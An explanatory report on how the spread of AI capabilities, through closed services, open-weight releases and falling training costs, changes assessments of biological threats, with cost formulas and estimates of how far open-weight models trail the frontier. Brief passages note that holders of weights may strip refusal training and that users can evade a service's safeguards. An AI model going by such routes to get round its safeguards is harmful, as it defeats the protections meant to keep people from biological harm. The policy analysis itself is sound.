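# How the spread of capable AI models changes assessments of biological threats

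## What it means for an AI capability to spread, and what a threat assessment contains

In AI policy, diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first achieves it to other actors. It usually starts with a handful of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Within months or a few years, other developers can match their capabilities for less money, and some publish their models for anyone to download. For translation or coding, this is mostly welcome. Biology is a harder case because some of the knowledge that helps people treat disease could also help someone cause it.

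*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several major developers added extra safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or checking who holds an account. A company's safeguards cover only its own models. Another developer could build an equally capable model a year later and choose not to add them, so anyone who assesses biological threats has to consider who else will get the capability and when.

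### Weights, access and possession

A trained AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs become useful. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the weights "capture what the model has learned". Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs about as much as copying any other large file.

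With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. People send requests through an app or a program, the model runs on those servers, and only the answer is sent back. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of such arrangements, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services that let customers train the model further on their own data. In all of these, the developer can watch for misuse, block an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether. These controls are imperfect, and users sometimes get answers that the developer meant to withhold, but the developer is in a position to notice.

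An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Because users run their own copies, the developer can't see their requests or cut off their access, as it could with a closed service. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Websites that host models can take a file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it and pass it on. Safeguards are also weaker. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, pointed out that a person who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse requests, however well that training resists ordinary users.

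Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. People often call these models "open source", but open-source software comes with its code and broad freedom to use it. The missing pieces matter little for a security assessment because the weights are enough to run the model and change it. Licences also matter little. Özcan and colleagues, for example, cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

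Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to a third party, speakers of less common languages can adapt it, and independent researchers can look for its flaws. Most downloadable models are far from able to help with a biological weapon. The concern is releasing a model above some level of ability, because the developer cannot undo the release if it proves to be a mistake. Closed weights can also become available through theft or a leak, though as of December 2025 no theft had been publicly confirmed.

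### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

"Advanced AI" can mean either the frontier, which keeps moving, or a fixed capability, which is a set level of ability such as helping a beginner with a given task. The policy researcher Helen Toner draws this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Although training the best model in the world costs more each year, matching what last year's best model could do quickly gets cheaper. Toner estimates that often only a couple of years pass between when a task needs a world-class computing cluster and when it runs on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop.

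For biological misuse, the level of AI capability that matters is fixed. Someone who wants help with a particular piece of work needs a model that is good enough for it, and gains nothing from a more capable one. The quantity that matters to an assessor is therefore the lag between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a more widely available model reaching it. Toner calls the period between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare.

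One reply is that the frontier still matters because defenders can always use a newer model to counter an older threat, for instance by designing vaccines. Toner grants that this may work in some cases and counts it as one part of preparing. It is a partial answer at best, because someone still has to test, manufacture and administer the vaccine, and a better model does only some of that work.

Trained AI models are software, which people can copy indefinitely. This makes them a poor match for nuclear weapons, the most frequent comparison. A state that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel, in plants that are large and hard to hide, and then move the material. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn call this excludability, meaning that suppliers control something others cannot get without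 them. Even with this physical bottleneck, nuclear controls took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military force, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recounts.

AI does have one physical input, the specialised chips that train and run models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compared them to uranium enrichment, since few states could enrich uranium at industrial scale and few actors have the computing power to build advanced models. The comparison is fair for training the next frontier model, but much weaker once a model is public, because running a model takes a small fraction of the hardware needed to train it. The computing power needed for a given AI capability also falls over time. Toner illustrates the effect by asking what would have happened if the uranium needed for a bomb had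 shrunk every year. Inspectors would have begun by watching a few enrichment plants and ended up watching everyone who owned a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

### The parts of a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a judgement of who might cause a harm, how able and willing they are, and how bad it would be. In the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Risk Lexicon* (2010), a threat has both the intent and the capability to do harm, whereas an adversary may have only the intent. Capability means the ability to attack by a particular method. Consequence is the effect of an event, which analysts commonly measure in human, economic and psychological terms and by the damage to an organisation's mission. Analysts use intent and capability to estimate how likely an attack is, and risk combines that likelihood with the consequence.

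Many analysts add opportunity, which is defined more loosely. It covers whether an actor who is willing and able can get what the attack requires, including materials, premises and time, without being stopped. Writers on AI use similar concepts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses a model's capabilities, the people who might misuse them, and the environment, meaning the conditions under which misuse could happen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI systems into tiers of risk by capability, accessibility and potential consequence together. A model's tier therefore depends on context, and the same ability can move up a tier when more people can reach it, even if the ability has not improved.

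In practice, threat assessments are rougher than the definitions suggest. MI5's *Threat Levels*, the British security service's account of how officials set the national terrorism threat level, lists capability, intentions, the available intelligence and the timescale as factors. The intelligence is "often fragmentary", and some attacks take years to plan while others come together quickly. DHS classes deliberate threats separately, as adaptive risk, because people, unlike floods, can deliberately change what they do in response to defenders.

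Assessors usually separate four classes of actor, because the same model can help some far more than others. Novices have at most a motive, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines them as people with less than undergraduate knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home. Trained individuals have skill and perhaps a workplace, but act alone. A study by MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, includes a disgruntled graduate student among its illustrative cases. Organised groups can divide the work, raise money and recruit. States have laboratories, salaried staff and secrecy, and presumably need a downloaded model least.

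The case for worrying about diffusion is mostly about novices. *Dark Speculation* (2025), drawing on Karnofsky's writing, describes little or no overlap between the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who would want to use one. If a model can stand in for an expert adviser, the overlap grows. Karnofsky presented this as a hypothesis in 2024, when he thought even the best models probably could not fill that role. Experts still disagree about how seriously to take lone actors, according to GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Bengio and colleagues describe a related dispute over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes experienced people more efficient.

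Uplift should show how much an AI model adds to a biological threat. It measures how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies among the priorities for biological security. A beginner may improve greatly and still fail, while a slight improvement may be enough for a trained person to succeed. Averaging their results would hide whether the model enabled anyone to succeed, which is what an assessor wants to know.

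### Why biology is hard to assess

Almost all useful knowledge in biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A vaccine researcher and someone planning to cause harm might use the same words to ask why an experiment failed. This makes it hard to infer intent from people's questions, and it means that blanket restrictions would also hinder beneficial research. Nuclear inspectors had a fairly sharp line between civil and military programmes, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that AI has no such line. The same problem applies to specialised biological models, which developers train on data such as protein or genome sequences rather than mainly on text, and most of these models are already open-weight.

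Biological attacks are also very rare. An insurer can estimate the risk of car theft from thousands of claims a year, but analysts of biological threats have too few cases to do the same. GovAI's report therefore combines the few historical attacks with comparable events from other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. Each of these sources has weaknesses, and the resulting numbers depend heavily on which comparisons the analyst thinks are apt.

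Information is also only part of what an attacker needs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a digital design does no physical harm until somebody produces it. That takes equipment, regulated materials and competent execution, and some experts think these barriers remain high for novices. Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally pick up only by working in a laboratory. It is unsettled how much of this skill a model can supply. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. This is evidence that some of the skill can be put into words, but much weaker evidence that a beginner given those words could do the work. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* judges that AI lowers informational barriers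 first and that physical barriers still matter but are weakening.

Researchers cannot legally or ethically test whether a model enables beginners to make a biological weapon. They use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones instead, and then have to argue how close the resemblance is. Evaluators withhold some sensitive results, and what governments know about other states is often classified. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) concluded from expert discussions that such gaps make it harder to set a credible baseline. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how much a new model has changed the threat.

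### One capability, followed outwards

Suppose a company trains a model that can coach a beginner through a biological task that used to require a trained person. The spread of this capability is the change in who has it, with the level of ability held fixed.

At first the model exists only inside the company, so outsiders are no more capable than before unless somebody steals the weights. But the timescale of the threat changes, because an assessor who hears of the result has reason to expect the same ability elsewhere later. If the company tells no one, the time before others gain the ability passes without anybody using it to prepare.

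Next the company offers the model as a closed service. This makes any customer who can get the relevant help more capable, but safeguards limit how many can. They restrict opportunity, because a would-be attacker needs an account, has to get past the model's refusals and risks leaving a record. Such records also help the assessor, who may learn from the company that people are trying to get this help.

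Some time later, a different developer publishes an open-weight model of the same ability. This is the largest single change in the sequence, and it mostly affects opportunity. The first company can still ban users, but a banned user can switch to the open-weight model. Less intelligence is available as well, because no developer sees the requests. A large model may still need rented servers, so a cloud provider may know who the customer is, though not necessarily what the customer is asking the model. Another release at the same level a month later would add little risk. Analysts call this addition marginal risk, meaning the increase over the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

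Finally, a smaller model reaches the same level and runs on a home computer, which removes the cloud provider and most of the cost. Beginners without money or connections now have the same access to the capability as everyone else. Even if each person has only a tiny chance of success, the overall risk grows with the number who could try. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that detection of misuse "has gone out the window" for models on local hardware. This is right about misuse of the model, but it overstates the difficulty of detecting misuse in general, because the user still has to obtain materials, find somewhere to work and keep the plan secret, and other people can notice something at each of these steps.

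The other parts of the assessment have changed much less. Downloading a model doesn't give anyone a grievance, though a person who already has one might turn to a method that used to look hopeless. The consequences of a successful attack are the same whether the model that helped the attacker ran in a data centre or on a laptop. They change only if other factors do, such as how early a health service can detect an outbreak or how much protective equipment it has in store.

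## Economic models of why capabilities spread

The imagined capability reached home computers because each later developer could match it for less money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a formal account of why the price falls and who benefits. Later research supplies some of the missing numbers and casts doubt on several of the paper's assumptions.

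### From dollars to performance

A developer spends i dollars on computing power to train a model. Hardware prices determine how many calculations the money buys, and Pilz and colleagues write this conversion as f_h. The efficiency of the training algorithms, f_a, determines how well a model performs after that many calculations. Performance p is then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word of unfamiliar text. Capabilities are the kinds of real-world problems the model can solve, and they are harder to measure. Performance usually rises smoothly with spending, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance is high enough.

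Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of calculations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy at image recognition every nine months. Multiplied together, these gains imply that the cost of reaching a given accuracy falls about 3.6-fold a year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of roughly 3.8-fold a year.

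When AI models become cheaper to develop, two things happen. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so developers that keep spending, including the leader, get better models. Because both effects occur together, smaller developers can keep matching earlier frontier models without catching up with the current ones.

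Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that each actor's spending stays constant from year to year, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and that nobody can use a model that somebody else trained. These assumptions are all false, but they make the basic mechanism easier to see.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A leading company trains the first model with some capability for $100 million, and the cost of matching it falls to a third each year. After t years the cost is $100 million ÷ 3^t, so an actor with a budget of B dollars can afford it after

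t = ln($100 million ÷ B) ÷ ln 3 years.

An actor with $30 million waits about 1.1 years to afford the capability, one with $1 million about 4.2 years, and one with $100,000 about 6.3 years. Because the cost falls by a constant proportion each year, even large differences in wealth produce modest differences in waiting time. Each tenfold reduction in budget adds only about 2.1 years.

The leader also benefits from falling costs. By the time the $1 million actor can afford the original capability, the leader's unchanged $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the leader still has a hundredfold advantage in effective spending. But the poorer actor now has that capability, and if it is dangerous, the leader's better model does not by itself take it away.

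### When leaders spend more each year

Frontier companies keep increasing their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

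Pilz and colleagues conclude that rising investment widens the leaders' advantage, and at the frontier it does. For a fixed capability, rising investment lengthens the lag between the leader and a smaller actor only because the leader gets there earlier. Suppose a capability would cost $900 million to train today, and the cost again falls to a third each year. A leader whose budget stays at $100 million reaches it in two years, while a leader who starts at $100 million and triples the budget every year reaches it in one. The actor with $1 million reaches it after about 6.2 years in both cases, so the lag grows from 4.2 years to 5.2.

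Heavier spending by the leading developer gives assessors more warning before a capability spreads, provided that someone tests the leading model and reports what it can do. It doesn't delay the date when a poorly funded actor can afford the capability, and could even bring it forward if some of the money funds research that others copy.

### Diminishing returns and performance ceilings

A leader whose spending grows exponentially might seem bound to pull further and further ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that on some measures the opposite eventually happens. They compared a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader whose investment grows about 3.6-fold a year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year for both, and algorithms 2.8-fold. The measure is loss, roughly a model's error at predicting text, which falls ever more slowly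 as computing grows. The leader's advantage after t years is

A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_i g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α)

where C₀ is the starting amount of computing, the three g's are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and investment, and A and α are constants that researchers estimated from earlier training runs. Both terms shrink towards zero, the leader's faster. The gap therefore opens, peaks and closes again, although the leader never stops outspending the small developer. With the main estimate of α the peak comes a little over three years after the small budget was last enough for a leading model. With an older estimate it takes about ten.

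Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which a government can direct its rules at a few companies. They acknowledge that the argument is strongest for models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether the gap would close in the same way for models trained by trial and error or on text written by other models, methods that developers now also use.

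The convergence is easier to see when performance has a ceiling. Computers could identify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and a richer developer can barely improve on that. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice-controlled device already understands every command it needs to. A ceiling weakens the performance effect for the leader but not the access effect, so everyone else catches up.

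Whether a ceiling exists depends partly on what is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a measure has an upper limit, the gap between the leader and the fixed-budget developer must eventually close. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows extremely slowly, below the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone now beats any human champion, so extra computing power adds nothing for that purpose, but a stronger engine can still help against another chess program.

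Fogelson and colleagues warn that claims about converging or diverging AI capabilities may reflect the choice of measure more than anything about the models. On an exam marked out of 100, rich and poor developers both end up near the top, which looks like convergence. But someone who values a drop from one error in a thousand to one in ten thousand will see the leader stay ahead on the same exam.

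### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed capability separates two policy targets, and it closely matches the two effects. A government that wants to know who might build the most powerful AI has a frontier target. The performance effect makes this easier, because the leading models keep coming from the few organisations that can pay for them. If a government instead wants to keep certain people from gaining a set level of ability, it has a fixed-capability target, which the access effect makes harder to meet every year.

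Toner considers export controls on chips useless for stopping somebody from putting eight of them in a basement, but far more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands in a leading training cluster. Fogelson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. If a capability has a ceiling, restricting a rival's computing power delays the rival but doesn't stop it, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving for everyone.

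Biological misuse is a fixed-capability target, since a model only has to be good enough to help. Fogelson and colleagues likewise count guiding a novice through a weapons-related task and automating a phishing campaign among the abilities whose harm may come mostly from a model crossing a threshold.

They add that some quantities relevant to misuse, such as the ability to adapt to active defenders, have no ceiling or depend on what an opponent does. This qualification probably matters more for cyberattacks than for a lone beginner in biology, who has a fixed problem and no need to outdo anyone. Frontier models could still matter for a state programme that is trying to stay ahead of other countries' defences.

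Biology has an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders develop new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a specialised biological model that predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. When a specialised model needs so little computing from the beginning, there may be no period in which only a few rich companies can build it.

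### Secret methods and scarce data

Pilz and colleagues doubted their own assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms. If leaders keep their best methods to themselves, their algorithms (f_a) improve faster than everyone else's, and the cost of catching up falls more slowly. OpenAI, for example, described the design and training of GPT-2 in some detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

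*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure how much secrecy matters. It uses scores on a broad knowledge test for 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 to separate the effects of computing power, shared progress and each company's own methods. At the frontier, computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance. Below the frontier, methods mattered a great deal, and some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same result.

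Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model that could reach a modest fixed score. Among major developers, the computing it needed fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and company methods contributing about equally. When they included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. These results show a large access effect in real models. But the company-specific half of the gain does not spread automatically, and they conclude that diffusion may be slower than people often assume. Their figures for several large closed models rely on outside estimates of training compute, though the main patterns held when they left those models out.

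Secrecy alone is unlikely to stop capabilities from spreading. In the analysis by Fogelson and colleagues, smaller developers eventually catch up on any measure that has a maximum, unless shared progress stops completely. Secrecy determines how long they take to catch up, which people preparing for a threat need to know.

Data can slow diffusion in a similar way. The formula assumes that a developer has enough data, but a company that held most of the good data in a field would keep its advantage even if chips became cheaper. In 2023 Pilz and colleagues cited a projection that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026. The industry has since put great effort into filtering text, generating it with other models and paying specialists to write it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the recent efficiency gains may come from better data rather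 than better algorithms. If so, poorer developers can benefit from those gains only when somebody publishes the data or they can extract similar data from an existing model.

### How fast the cost is falling

The worked example depends on how fast costs fall, and estimates of this vary widely. Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The most cited figure, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined results from many tests into one scale and estimated sixfold, while an alternative method gave ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

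Scher (2025) argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that these studies mostly measure the wrong thing for understanding diffusion. They focus on how far better algorithms push the frontier, whereas diffusion depends on how quickly others can reproduce existing capabilities with little compute. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can learn from models that have achieved it. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025, found the one trained with the least compute at each level of ability, and fitted a trend to these over time. The compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold using a weighted average.

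A critic replied that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by setting the starting amount of training compute too high. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold a year and the average dropped to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The estimate still has other problems. Newer developers may train their models to do well on the tests, and newer models often use more compute when they answer a question, which the training figures don't include. The rates for individual levels of ability ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that a few data points can change the result enormously. Scher guesses that the true rate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 200-fold.

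Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though its author says this might change from day to day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold. The main estimate tracks the cost of running models.

The table applies these rates to the actor with $1 million and the capability that first costs $100 million. It also accounts for chip performance per dollar, which has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

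| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing for a fixed level | Wait for the $1 million actor |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 3.5 years (1.9 to 5.6) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.7 years (1.1 to 4.2) |
| Scher | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.4 years (0.8 to 4.2) |

The published estimates are consistent with a wait of either ten months or more than five years, which would require very different preparations. The threefold fall in the worked example is near the slow end of those estimates.

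### Why small developers may gain less

All of these calculations assume that a better algorithm benefits rich and poor developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods, changing one component at a time, and measuring how much computing each change saved. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than half. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

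Much of the difference seems to come from improvements that help more when a developer has more computing. The most important was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its predecessor needed about 8 times as much computing to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the computing typical of notable models in 2023, which was well below what the largest training runs used, and could explain a gain of about 3,400-fold. A developer with a tiny budget would have gained perhaps 20-fold, a smaller gain than a decade of better hardware provides. On this evidence, the $1 million actor in the example would wait longer than the formula implies.

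Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation extends the results across about five orders of magnitude of computing power, and the experiments left out improvements in data and everything after 2023.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues and the 8,000-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues observed when they included small developers can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because they describe different situations. Gundlach and colleagues asked what better training methods do for a developer who starts from nothing. Real small developers can build on larger existing models, and Scher deliberately counts this help because future developers will have it too. Algorithmic progress probably does little for a small developer working alone, but it may greatly help one who can borrow from the leaders.

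### What a released model does to the wait

The assumption that people can use only the models they train themselves matters more than any of the growth rates, and it fails when models are distilled, stolen or openly released. In the worked example, the actor with $30 million can train the capable model after 1.1 years. If that actor then publishes the weights, everybody with enough hardware to run the model has the capability too. The actor with $1 million gets it three years sooner than it would by training its own model.

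How soon would-be attackers can get a capable model depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish one, and the attackers' own budgets hardly matter. Faster algorithmic progress still helps that developer build it sooner. Once the weights are public, attackers need to pay only to run the model, and that cost is falling too. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimate that the effective size of the model a user can run on a fixed budget grows about ninefold each year, and they find that such users close the gap with the frontier much sooner than people who have to train their own models.

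### Stronger models as a defence

Because of the performance effect, the organisations that first built a dangerous capability will usually have a better model by the time that capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that advantage for defence. For example, a leading company's model could look for software weaknesses and help fix them before an attacker with a weaker model found them. Even near a performance ceiling, when the models are almost equally good, a company with far more computing power could run more copies of its model or run them faster.

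They say this holds only if the defender has a large enough advantage, which is more likely against an individual than against a state that trains its own models. Somebody also has to build the defence. Companies may have no commercial reason to, in which case governments would have to pay for it. A system that protects a sensitive network also needs permission to operate there.

They worry most about the balance between offence and defence, meaning how much easier it is to cause a given harm than to prevent it. Biotechnology is their leading example of a field where attackers may have the advantage. They write that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody had developed with a somewhat weaker model.

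Their evidence for this is thin, consisting of the protein example and a review of military technologies in which the balance varied widely from case to case. Fogelson and colleagues are more cautious, saying that diffusion alone does not determine which side benefits. Attack and defence may draw on different abilities, so a small lead in one could outweigh a large lead in the other. Still, the doubt is serious enough that relying on better models as the main protection against biological misuse would be unwise. Pilz and colleagues also recommend protections that do not depend on having the better model, such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

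### Why the theory gives no dates

Pilz and colleagues say their curves are purely conceptual and are not estimates of how steep the real ones are. In the theory, large investors gain a capability first and poorer actors gain it later, and certain factors shorten or lengthen the wait. The later mathematical work is also about the long run. Fogelson and colleagues stress that a gap can widen for years before it closes, even on a measure where it is certain to close eventually.

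Better estimates of algorithmic progress would narrow the range but not give an exact date. The formula requires the cost of the first model that had the capability, which companies rarely publish. It also requires a known performance level for that capability, and nobody knows what score on a general test corresponds to being able to help a beginner in a laboratory. The date of an open release also depends on a company's decision, which no cost curve can predict.

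## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

Several groups have used the release dates of past open-weight models to measure how far they lag behind closed models. Their recent estimates for general ability range from about two to eight months. Eight months allows much more preparation than two, so it matters how much of that range comes from the models and how much from differences in how the groups measure the lag.

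### From test scores to a lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare the dates when closed and open-weight models first reached a given score on the same test. This works for only a year or two, because by then the best models answer nearly everything correctly, researchers have moved on to a harder test, and few people run old models on the new one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that no single set of tests can compare models from different eras, so it scored each model relative to the best result of its era. On that scale, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, got 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older.

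Exam boards face the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and they can solve it with item response theory. If enough questions appear on more than one paper, a statistical model can estimate every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, and so rank pupils who never answered the same questions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, treats AI models as the pupils and test tasks as the questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

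p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ solves it half the time. Neither θ nor δ can be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), as e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

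In May 2026 CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 tests, using a scale on which each additional 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times the odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), DeepSeek V4 Pro would have odds of 0.72 to 1 and solve it about 42% of the time.

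The same 460-point gap matters much less on easy tasks. On tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 89% of the time, and a user might hardly notice the difference. On tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds about 7% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so if the two errors are independent, the ratio of the two models' odds of success could be anywhere from about 10 to 16.

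Evaluators can convert a gap in scores into a lag in months by finding when a closed model reached the open-weight model's current score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models over time, and these were roughly eight months apart too. The trend lines compare two countries, so they serve as an estimate of the open-weight lag only because the leading Chinese models have mostly been open-weight.

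The formula treats ability as a single quantity, but the gap between models varies from test to test. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on one mathematics competition. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, and on a set of cybersecurity problems they scored 71% and 32%. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software, natural sciences, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and different weights would narrow or widen the overall gap between the two models.

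### The published estimates

Epoch AI has tracked the lag for longest, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests into one score. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for several weeks in the summer of 2024.

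Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because four months is well inside the October estimate's interval and Epoch had switched from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days.

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell when the Chinese company Z.ai published a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

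Cybersecurity has the most detailed measurements of any single field. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the model did as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer exercises, in which a model must work through a simulated computer network, it only matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the longer exercises less weight because it has fewer of them. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months, so the lag in this field had shortened.

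GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, came out within months. Barry used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) and placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tracked a single ability in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic, where they work, had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. About five months after that announcement, they judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong capabilities of this kind. This comparison is the closest thing in print to a measured lag for a fixed dangerous capability, though it warrants some caution because Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai.

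Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind the frontier. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, used data from METR, a research group that measures the length, in hours of human work, of the tasks AI models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

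The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release in December. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the lag on this measure would grow from about three months to about six.

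| Estimate | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|
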